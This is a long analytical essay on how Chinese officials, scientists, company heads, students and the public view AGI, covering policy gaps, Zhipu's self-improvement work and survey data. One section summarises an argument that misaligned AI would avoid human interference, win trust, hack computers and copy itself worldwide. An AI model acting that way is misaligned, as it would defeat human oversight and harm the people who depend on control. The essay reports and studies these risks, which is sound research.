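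### What Beijing has not decided

China has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, said in August 2026 that the country was accelerating research into one, and Concordia AI reported in October that experts had drafted their own versions. It is unclear whether the government will adopt any of them, or whether a law would cover models that companies use only internally.

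The government also hasn't said who would test frontier models. Developers may commission outside safety assessments but don't have to. Asia Society lists the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the planning agency, the security services and the army among the bodies with a stake in the subject. Any of them could argue that it should be in charge.

Open models are harder to regulate, because a regulator can order a company to fix a chatbot but can't recall weights people have already downloaded. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. A binding rule on loss of control would therefore have to apply before release, when it would burden Chinese companies the most.

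## What Chinese scientists and company heads say

Chinese scientists and company heads talk about AGI much more freely than officials do. Nearly all the prominent ones think it is possible, and several company heads say their purpose is to build it. The scientists are more likely to warn of catastrophe, and many of them doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI. These views come only from people who chose to speak, often with something to gain.

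Chinese scientists and company heads can speak freely about AGI partly because the Party has no settled line on it. Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway where the leadership hasn't formed a clear opinion.

### Scientists on whether AGI is possible and near

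Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, argued in 2015 that machines could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle to copying the brain in hardware or simulation, and expected the copy to have advantages over the original. It could run without rest, work with any number of other machines and improve itself. At the time he expected AGI in about 2045, and in 2024 he thought it was 20 years away. ChatGPT seems to have barely changed his forecast, which is far later than Dario Amodei's.

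Gao Wen, the Shenzhen laboratory director who says development is paramount, wrote an article in February 2025 about AI's move from "weak" to "strong". Weak AI does particular jobs, while strong AI would have general abilities like a person's. Gao evidently thinks AGI is possible, but describing a move from weak to strong doesn't show whether he expects it by 2030 or by 2060.

Other scientists stress the limits of present AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected many of their objections:

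- Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, thinks language models waste computing power and don't truly understand the physical world.
- Xu Bo and Pu Muming of the Chinese Academy of Sciences point out that brains have many types of neuron with selective connections, while artificial networks grow mainly by adding more neurons, layers and connections.
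- Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says that models forget old skills as they learn new ones, and don't know when they are wrong.
- Zhu Songchun compares work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

The critics mostly object to a method and are not sceptics about AGI itself. Zhu, for example, thinks he has already built an infant version of AGI with a different method.

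Some of the criticisms also look weaker now. Zhu listed poor mathematical reasoning among the reasons language models can't lead to AGI, but GLM-5.2 got almost full marks on CAISI's school mathematics test. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), used to argue that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world", but no step in his July 2026 plan for reaching AGI requires a body.

### The argument for catastrophe

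Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, made the case for taking catastrophe seriously in a 2024 article in *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Zhang Ya-Qin was another of its authors, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that plans and acts on its own to achieve goals.
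2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such AI has the goals its makers intended.
3. AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to avoid human interference.
4. If it were capable enough, it could win people's trust, break into computers and copy itself to servers around the world, and people might then be unable to stop it.

The argument depends on AI becoming more capable faster than people learn to control it, not on a date. Yao, Zhang and their co-authors therefore wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

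Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that people have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. In the nearer term, he said, people have no defence against AI that exploits human weaknesses. To keep superintelligence from being indifferent to people, Zeng proposes building AI that resembles a human mind. He believes that only AI that copies the brain's structure and the way it evolved can be truly beneficial to people. That resemblance is a weak guarantee, because people have driven many other species to extinction.

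Huang worries mainly that AI learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people do, which he calls frightening. In their 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI, he, Gao and five colleagues named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds the paper muddled. Huang and his colleagues first say evolutionary algorithms are a feasible way to give AI human values, then say this would be extremely difficult and that the only way is to emulate a whole brain. The paper shows that senior Chinese scientists took the problem seriously before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that they had a plan to solve it.

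Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks AI can be dangerous before it reaches AGI. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks that nobody can fully control and to deepfake fraud. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

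These scientists' views on policy are less consistent. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, but by mid-2025 he preferred strengthening safeguards to limiting AI's capabilities. His academy hasn't produced much research on safeguards. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more about his concerns. He argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

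### Routes that do not depend on bigger language models

Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with state support. According to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the institute has recruited about 30 top scientists who trained at leading American and British universities. Its slogan is "small data, big task". A language model does the reverse, training on trillions of words for the small task of predicting the next word. A child learns to do an open-ended range of things from far less data. Zhu thinks this is because a child has values, which make it want to explore and set itself new tasks.

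He therefore wants to build values into the AI from the beginning instead of correcting a finished model's answers. His test for general AI covers vision, language, movement, learning and values, which range from basic self-interest to the interests of a group. This approach would be convenient for the Party, since whoever chose the values could choose socialist ones. Zhu also presents it as a solution to the safety problem, but its safety would depend on how correct the values are, and an agent that runs errands in a virtual town is not evidence that the method works on anything more powerful.

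Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead works on brain-inspired spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons send short pulses whose timing carries information, as it does in the brain. These networks could use much less energy than ordinary ones, but they are harder to train.

The largest practical trial is in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In one, the academy's Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone are building a general AI platform for the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. In the other, an institute under Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, runs a "large-scale social simulator". Its developers say it models a virtual society of millions of people, so that officials can try out a policy before adopting it. The developers also want AI to become more general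 by learning from this simulated world.

The Wuhan programme is less of an alternative to large generative models than it sounds, because its industrial platform depends on one, Zidong Taichu, which has a claimed 100 billion parameters. A city government could also want the simulator for other uses without expecting AGI. Zhu says it can monitor population flow and give early warnings, and one group at Tsinghua has used similar technology to study how inflammatory messages spread.

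### How CSET concluded that China is racing

CSET's researchers work from public sources, many in Chinese, that few other Western analysts have read as widely. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, lists the people and institutions working on machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. The team also built a prototype system to monitor them.

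For their 2025 report on language models, CSET's researchers collected public statements by leading scientists. They then looked for matching research in papers since 2021 that had mainly Chinese authors and mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 35 in CSET's database and 43 more on the web, and discarded 15 as off topic. An expert reviewed the other 63 and chose 24 as examples of Chinese work on the models' weaknesses.

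This method can show that such research exists, but not how common it is. The search had no American comparison group, and American researchers also write about the faults of language models. Several of the 24 papers are about improving language models rather than replacing them. One is about adapting them to new tasks with fewer resources. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who went on to build two of China's strongest language models, co-wrote another about controlling their output.

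Hannas and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion in the Wuhan report. They wrote that DeepSeek's success confirmed a race between China and the United States to build AGI, and that AGI was a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. The evidence that DeepSeek has this goal is good, since its profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, describes the company as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". The institutes' aims are also fairly clear from their public statements.

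For the government, the conclusion depends on what *tongyong rengong zhineng* means. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the phrase meant more broadly capable AI, whether less capable than people, about as capable, or more so. They also thought it unproductive to ask who would reach AGI first. In the Wuhan report they define AGI as matching or exceeding human skills at most cognitive operations. If they were right in 2022, the government could be sincerely pursuing *tongyong rengong zhineng* without racing to build AGI as the Wuhan report defines it.

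### National intent or ordinary research funding

Some evidence points to a deliberate national policy. The 2025 guide for AGI projects from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main research funder, covered simulations of the kind used in Wuhan. In March 2024 the senior science official Wu Zhaohui said that China must explore the development of general AI by multiple paths. His wording, 多路径地探索通用人工智能发展, is very close to the clause in the five-year plan outline two years later. The clause may therefore have come from science officials who wanted to fund several lines of research. That would explain its weak verb and why the outline also mentions a brain-inspired system.

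But science agencies normally fund several lines of research. The US Defense Department gave Zhu multiple grants when he worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, and *Newsweek* put his American government funding at $30 million. Chinese grants to Zhu are no more proof that Beijing intends to build AGI than the Defense Department's grants are proof that the Pentagon does.

Zhu told high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Mao-era programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. He was asking for support, and his comparison doesn't show that the officials agreed.

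The scale suggests that they didn't. Wuhan's AI computing centre, which hosts Zidong Taichu, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 400 Nvidia H100 chips. These research routes may need less computing power than language models, so a small computer doesn't prove a lack of ambition. But a national AGI programme modelled on "two bombs, one satellite" would presumably also have a deadline, a central command and priority access to scarce chips, and there is no public sign of any of these.

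### What company heads say they are building

Company heads are more direct about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. He is one of the more credible believers because his hedge fund was then paying for DeepSeek, so he didn't need to persuade outside investors. An ambitious goal does also help to attract good researchers, though. Yang Zhilin has also made AGI the stated aim of his company, Moonshot, but he was raising large sums from investors at the time.

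Eddie Wu went further in a September 2025 speech, calling AGI a certainty and only a starting point, with superintelligence as the ultimate goal. In his account, AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to help them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu heads China's largest cloud company and was speaking at its annual conference. Customers who believe him will expect to need much more computing power. But Alibaba's ambition predates the AI boom. In June 2021, its research academy described a new model as part of an effort to lead the world in AGI.

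Robin Li of Baidu is the best-known sceptic. In May 2024 he said AGI was more than ten years away, and complained that AI was improving too slowly. He has long urged companies to concentrate on applications. This suits Baidu, but the company could also have raised its share price by promising AGI.

Tang Jie gives the fullest statement in his letter to Zhipu's staff of 11 July 2026, which appears in 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信：“GLM时刻”之后，什么是更重要的事* (2026) ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie's internal letter"). He defines AGI as the combined intelligence of all humanity, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. This is far more demanding than Wu's standard of 80% of what humans can do. Tang thinks AI must learn first to carry out tasks that last months or years, then to work in self-running groups of agents, and finally to improve itself. After that he expects self-awareness,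 emotion, consciousness and superintelligence.

To support this, Tang cites an argument from Google DeepMind that superintelligence could arrive even if no single model ever became smarter than a person. Suppose the number of AGI systems running at once started at about 1,000 and grew tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. If they all thought a hundred times faster than people and could freely copy each other's experience, together they would amount to a superintelligence. The argument assumes that many fast copies can do what no single copy can, which is plausible for searching software for flaws but less clear for inventing relativity. It also implies that computing power is decisive, which would put a Chinese company at a disadvantage.

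Wu and Tang don't easily fit jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, though the impression may still be right about how the companies think of danger. Tang writes that research on superintelligence and its alignment must advance together. He promises resources on the order of 10 billion, presumably yuan, for understanding how models reach their decisions, which would be about 14 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. He also promises to release Zhipu's best model for anyone to download. At a time when Beijing was considering limits on foreign access, Tang argued that security comes from openness and not from barriers, as Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*. Openness helps outsiders find flaws in today's models, but it would be a strange policy for a model that might escape human control.

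### AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement became a common topic among Chinese developers in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist called the concept "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. He may have meant that it is obviously right or that it is nothing special, but neither would show that he expects an intelligence explosion.

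Zhipu has committed the most money. On 12 September it announced a sale of shares and convertible bonds to raise about HK$39 billion. QbitAI's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu gives an early look at GLM-6.0") reports that about 60% is for Zhipu's next models, a system the company calls "fully self-training", and computing power. Zhipu would need chips and new models anyway, so press reports that all of this 60% is for recursive self-improvement are exaggerated. The rest is for business expansion, working capital and improving its capital structure. None of the money is specifically for safety, although the research budget could cover some safety work.

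Zhipu defines full self-training as a loop in which each GLM model trains in an environment that the previous one built. The loop has three parts:

- Models generate and check training data, with people inspecting samples.
- Agents turn real-world jobs into training tasks, and write the programs that judge whether a model has succeeded.
- Models rewrite the software that trains and runs them.

Only the third part has published results. Tang wrote in September that GLM-5.3-Flash had tripled the throughput of its own computing system in two weeks, according to Ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Tang Jie: Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"). Throughput is the amount of work a system does in a given time. In one case the model found code that was doing the same calculation four times and restructured it to run 1.71 times faster. People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed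 every risky change.

Tang described this as the smallest loop and said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement. He was right to add that caution, because a model that runs three times faster is cheaper to use but no more intelligent. Once the wasted calculations are gone, further savings will be harder to find, whereas an intelligence explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier. But Zhipu is short of chips, and getting three times as much work from each one lets it run more experiments.

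Other Chinese researchers are more doubtful. Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's AI team, says in Ifeng's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* ("AI giants hit the brakes, but real RSI is still far away", 2026) that only partial loops of recursive self-improvement (RSI) work so far. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November Tang was calling RSI a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

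### WIRED's report from Beijing

In June 2026 WIRED published *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*, an account of a major AI conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Session topics included recursive self-improvement and humanoid robots, and guests included Whitfield Diffie, co-inventor of public-key cryptography. "Too" in the headline implies that Chinese experts were about as worried as American ones.

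The event was probably the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference of 12–13 June. A Chinese reporter there found the atmosphere much calmer than in previous years, according to National Business Daily's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) ("AI's gala night changes stars again"). The reporter was looking for excitement about new companies, so people could have been calm about start-ups and still frightened of AI.

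The public discussion of self-improvement was also fairly relaxed. Luo said models still lagged behind top researchers in asking valuable questions, but the gap was shrinking. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua compared AI that makes AI to machines that make machines, and said people should remain the driving force. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore thinks weak AI can't improve itself in a closed environment and needs feedback from real users. If so, AI can improve itself only as fast as people use the product, at least at first.

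The WIRED report is decent evidence that some senior people in Beijing are worried, but a headline about the experts one reporter met can't show how many others agree. Worry was a familiar attitude by September. In TMTPost's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分* ("RSI is overheated and partly hype, says a working researcher"), the interviewer introduced a researcher as someone who wasn't panicking while everyone else feared losing control of AI.

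### Why these speakers are not a sample

Scientists who think AGI is nonsense have little reason to give speeches about it, so public statements are likely to overstate how many Chinese scientists are worried. As an invented example, suppose that China has 200 leading AI scientists and that 20 of them fear catastrophe. If 15 of those 20 speak publicly about AGI, but only 5 of the other 180 do, three-quarters of the scientists whom outsiders hear will be worried, compared with a tenth of the whole group.

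The bias depends on why people are speaking:

| Reason to speak | Examples | Belief that outsiders will probably overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raising capital | Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin | AGI is near |
| Selling computing power | Eddie Wu | AI will need far more of it |
| Seeking state support | Zhu Songchun | AGI is a matter of national importance |
| Working with foreign scientists on safety | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | AI could cause a catastrophe |
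| Selling security products | Zhang Bo | Present AI is already dangerous |

The speakers may still be sincere. Yao may work with Hinton because he is worried, and Tang may have founded Zhipu because he believes in AGI. But it is hard to generalise from them to people who didn't do these things.

Tang's letter shows how closely a company head's stated beliefs can be tied to his company's finances. He sent it three days after some of Zhipu's early shareholders became free to sell their shares, and two days after the company sold new shares for about HK$31 billion. By September the price of new shares had fallen by more than half, and Zhipu was raising money again.

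Most of the safety statements that Logogram collected were in Chinese, and many came from speeches at events in China that were not promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners. But a Chinese audience can include investors and officials who award grants, whom speakers may want to impress. Company statements are also limited as evidence because, as Geopolitechs points out, a company may have no shared definition of AGI, and its head may be expressing a personal view.

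Similar pressures affect American statements, since American company heads also raise capital and worried American scientists also sign open letters. In China, the Party also influences what people say, so the gap between the two groups' public statements could be larger or smaller than the gap between their beliefs. Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems. Tang's admission that Zhipu was far from recursive self-improvement is unusually credible for a public statement, because he had asked investors to fund recursive self-improvement five days earlier.

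## Surveys of Chinese researchers, students and the public

People have less reason to exaggerate in an anonymous survey than in a speech to investors. In the surveys on whether AI would one day match or surpass human intelligence, half or more of the Chinese respondents thought it would. AI researchers educated in Asia expected this sooner than those educated in North America.

The answers about danger are much less consistent. In 2021, 68% of respondents to a Chinese survey said that strong AI would pose a risk to human existence. In 2024, only 17% of students at China's two leading universities saw AI as a threat to the human race.

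None of these surveys was designed to sample top political leaders, officials or company heads. Leading scientists are the only elite group with separate results, which come from just 63 people.

### The 44-year gap of 2016

The best-known finding is that researchers from Asia expected human-level AI 44 years sooner than North Americans did. It comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 answered.

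The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI. Respondents overall gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. Those with first degrees from Asia gave 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America gave 74. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

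Grace and colleagues found that North Americans put the date nearly three times as far away as Asian respondents did, even after controlling for seniority, citations, gender and the wording of the question.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on what the machines are supposed to do. The table shows how many years after 2016 each group thought the chance of this would reach 50%.

| What machines could do | Educated in Asia | Educated in North America |
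|---|---|---|
| Every task | 30 | 74 |
| Every occupation | 104 | 169 |
| The job of a surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| The job of a shop assistant | 10 | 20 |
| The job of a truck driver | 10 | 11 |
| The job of an AI researcher | 109 | 124 |

The last row, on AI that could do an AI researcher's job, is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. Respondents educated in Asia thought such AI was more than a century away, and Europeans gave the shortest estimate, 80 years.

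The Asian answers are also inconsistent, since a machine that did every task better than people would do AI research better too. The questions about every task and every occupation went to different people, so perhaps nobody gave both answers. But a group with a settled view of the future would not put the same event 30 years away under one description and 109 years away under another.

### Who counts as Chinese in these surveys

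Grace and colleagues grouped respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates, and note that many of the Asian respondents had since left Asia. A Tsinghua graduate working for Google in California would count as Chinese.

Later samples show how much this can matter. Among the AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 49% came from Asia but only 18% lived there. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) draws on a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 study, and only 21 of its 524 respondents were known to live in China.

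The Chinese figure of 28 years also comes from a small group. Only 259 people answered the question about every task. If about three in ten of them had studied in Asia, as in the survey as a whole, the figure for China is based on fewer than 80 people's answers. It is decent evidence about Chinese-educated researchers who published at international conferences, many of them abroad, but much weaker evidence about the scientists who advise Beijing.

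### A smaller gap in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in October 2023, seven years later, and still found a gap. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they offered $50 each to researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The whole sample estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, and respondents educated in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

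The gaps of 44 and 11 years are not directly comparable, because the first is between Asia and North America and the second is between Asia and all other regions combined. In 2016 the Asian forecast was only 15 years earlier than that of the whole sample, which included the Asian respondents. On a like-for-like basis the gap has probably narrowed, but by much less than 33 years. It may have narrowed because ChatGPT convinced many Western researchers of something their Asian-educated colleagues already expected.

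How the question was asked affected the forecasts more than the respondents' region did. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half estimated the probability for a given year, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

Respondents educated in Asia were more hopeful about AI and, on one measure, also more worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. On a separate question about the probabilities of good and bad outcomes, all regional groups gave a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome. The Asian group's median for an "extremely good" outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for the North American group. People tend to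 answer such questions in round numbers, so a few respondents can move a median from 5% to 10%. The Asian group includes people who studied in India, Japan and South Korea as well as China.

### The Chinese Academy of Sciences survey

Zeng and Sun (2023) surveyed people in China for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. Zeng is the Academy scientist who warned the UN Security Council about superintelligence. From May to July 2021, his team published an open questionnaire and shared it with friends and groups on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. They collected 1,032 valid replies, about 29% of them from people who worked on AI.

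By "strong AI" they meant AI that can do everything people can, or more. The term therefore covers both AGI and superintelligence.

Sixty-three of the replies came from holders of academic honours, whom the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and three professional societies helped invite. Their answers are the closest thing to an anonymous poll of China's leading AI scientists.

| Question about strong AI | All respondents | Holders of academic honours |
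|---|---|---|
| Can people achieve it? | 76% yes | 81% yes |
| Should they develop it? | 77% yes | 79% yes |
| Does it pose a risk to human existence? | 68% yes | 72% yes |

Many respondents must have said yes to both of the last two questions. Among the honoured scientists, for example, 79% favour developing strong AI and 72% consider it an existential risk, so at least 51% hold both views. Gao Wen's position, that AI has serious risks but development is paramount, therefore seems to have been common among senior scientists well before ChatGPT.

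The survey is also some evidence that the scientists who publicly warn of catastrophe aren't just a vocal minority. But a yes/no question doesn't measure how worried people are, because someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly answer yes. The recruitment may also have inflated the figure, since people who know Zeng are probably more likely than most to share his concerns.

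Few of the honoured scientists thought strong AI was near. When asked which animal autonomous AI could match by 2030, 21% chose the fruit fly and 16% the rat. Only 5%, or about three people, chose humans.

In the survey, 89% of respondents chose a date for the arrival of strong AI. The most popular answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". The other respondents apparently thought it would never happen. People often misreport these results. For example, Corvino and Li (2024) write in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, that around 90% of respondents believed strong AI would only appear after 2120.

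Zeng and Sun encourage this mistake with an unclear summary. They also compare their 89% with a foreign survey's date of 2109 and conclude that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI later than foreigners do. But 2109 seems to be the year by which experts saw a 90% chance of human-level AI, which is a different quantity, so the comparison doesn't support that conclusion.

### Views on a pause

Zeng's organisations ran another online survey in the week after the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. The results are in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). The 566 respondents, from most of China's provinces, divided almost evenly:

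- 33% supported a pause, including 6% who wanted to stop all research on large models.
- 31% opposed it.
- 30% thought a pause would have no effect.

Opposition was highest among people who worked on large models, at 46%. Some opponents called the letter "just a show", while some supporters wrote about loss of control and threats to human existence.

By contrast, 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Among those who worked on large models, the figure was 81%, which is high given that the rules would cover their own work. But the question didn't mention any drawbacks of such a framework or any particular danger, and respondents could have been thinking of biased or rude chatbots. The result is evidence of support for regulation, but only weak evidence of fear of AGI.

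### Interviews about intelligence explosions

The newest evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

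Participants who knew the Chinese research community said scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there. These participants must have been a small part of a small group. Field and colleagues quote only one of them on the subject, a professor from China, who said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, respond to the idea by saying it is impossible or years away. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented".

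This is one person's impression of the views of social media users, rather than of a sample of researchers. "Impossible" and "years away" are also very different beliefs. The professor doesn't seem to share the scepticism, and told the interviewers that self-improving AI would reduce companies' need for researchers. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative.

The interviews also suggest that scepticism may not be peculiar to China. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, and academics were more doubtful than staff of the leading AI companies, defined as only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Impacts' international *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) supports this. Of the researchers who answered a question about the argument for an intelligence explosion, 47% thought the argument unlikely to be right and 29%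 thought it likely. If Chinese academics are sceptical, they resemble many academics elsewhere, and the unusual group is the staff of a few American companies.

The professor's description of the companies may already be out of date, given how much Chinese developers talked about self-improvement in 2026.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In April 2024 Corvino and Li surveyed students at China's two most prestigious universities, 510 at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. They recruited through each university's "Treehole", an online forum open only to current students, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan.

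The main results were these:

| Statement or question | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US | 26% | 61% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
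| AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race | 17% | 64% |

The article's opening summary misprints two of these figures, giving 31% for regulation and 7% for cooperation. Some later accounts may repeat the error.

Most of the 61% of students who disagreed with the statement on cooperation probably think safe AI requires the two countries to work together. The result is usually taken to mean that all of them do, but a student who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the governments did would also have disagreed.

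Students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had put AI last in a similar poll a year earlier, so the ranking doesn't show that Chinese students are unusually unconcerned about AI. When the students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. They seem to think that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but that extinction would be one of its worst possible effects.

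The 17% is hard to interpret because of how the question about the human race is worded. The English version asks how worried people are, but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement that the threat is possible. A student who considered the threat real but remote could have answered either way. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), 40% of respondents wanted extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. This result is similarly hard to interpret, because people can want that even for a risk they consider small.

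The students may also have censored themselves. The survey was anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Corvino and Li point out that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the government's position. Fear of the authorities is less likely to have affected answers to the question about intelligence, because the Party has no settled line on it.

The survey covers a future elite, so it is better evidence about the people Chinese AI companies are hiring than about the people who govern China. Some of the students may already work for DeepSeek or Moonshot, but few will run a ministry before the 2050s, and their views could change long before then.

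### What public polls can show

In opinion polls, the Chinese public is far more positive about AI than the American public. In a 2022 Ipsos poll cited by Corvino and Li, 78% of Chinese respondents said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the figures at over 85% and under 45%, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The essay also cites a 2025 KPMG report in which 73% of Chinese respondents and 52% of Americans were willing to trust AI's output at work.

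People can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still fear it. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) compared 60 people in China with 52 in Germany. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but perceived risks counted for more in their overall judgement of AI than in the Germans'. The samples were too small and too casually recruited to represent either country. But the paper also cites a 2022 study with a similar pattern, in which Chinese respondents accepted AI more readily than Germans but feared it just as much.

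Enthusiasm also varies with how AI is used. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* cites a survey in which only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies using facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. It also notes that in a 2019 world poll, 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" when asked about AI.

These polls don't show what Chinese elites believe about AGI. They are about AI products and their benefits, and a person can like a translation app without having any view on superintelligence. Public opinion may also follow official opinion rather than shape it, since state media present AI as a source of national strength. Nor does a country's public mood necessarily match its leaders' expectations. The American public is less excited about AI than the Chinese public, yet American company heads are the people most likely to predict AGI within a few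 years.

### Enthusiasm and the fear of being left behind

The essay in Asterisk argues that much of the Chinese enthusiasm is really anxiety. It traces this anxiety to the 1990s, when the government restructured state-owned industry. Over 24 million workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, while the south-east coast grew rich. Many people concluded that nobody could stop such changes and that the state would not rescue those who failed to adapt.

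The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they fear there won't be another. People once rushed to learn English, and later to learn to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have the agent OpenClaw installed.

Someone with this attitude might tell a pollster that AI is beneficial in the way English was, as something they couldn't risk missing. The essay reports that 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI although 49% believed it would replace jobs, which fits this attitude well.

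The argument is plausible, but these polls can't confirm it, because people who love AI and people who are afraid of falling behind would give the same answer. The 95% who accept AI may include many who expect it to create better jobs than it destroys. Even if the argument is right, the fear is about work and status, so it isn't evidence of a hidden Chinese fear of extinction.

A version of the argument could apply to political leaders. The essay quotes the slogan "those who fall behind get beaten", which Mao Zedong adapted from Stalin and Chinese officials still use. A leader who believed the slogan would promote AI energetically whether AGI was five years away, fifty years away or impossible.

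### The results side by side

The surveys seem to contradict one another mainly because they measure different beliefs about AGI. The table groups the main results by belief.

| Belief | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 1,032 people in China, 2021 | 76% say people can achieve strong AI | Zeng and Sun |
| Possible | 1,028 elite students, 2024 | 50% expect AI to become more intelligent than humans | Corvino and Li |
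| Near | Researchers educated in China, 2016 | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2044 | Grace and colleagues |
| Near | Honoured scientists in China, 2021 | 5% expect human-level AI by 2030 | Zeng and Sun |
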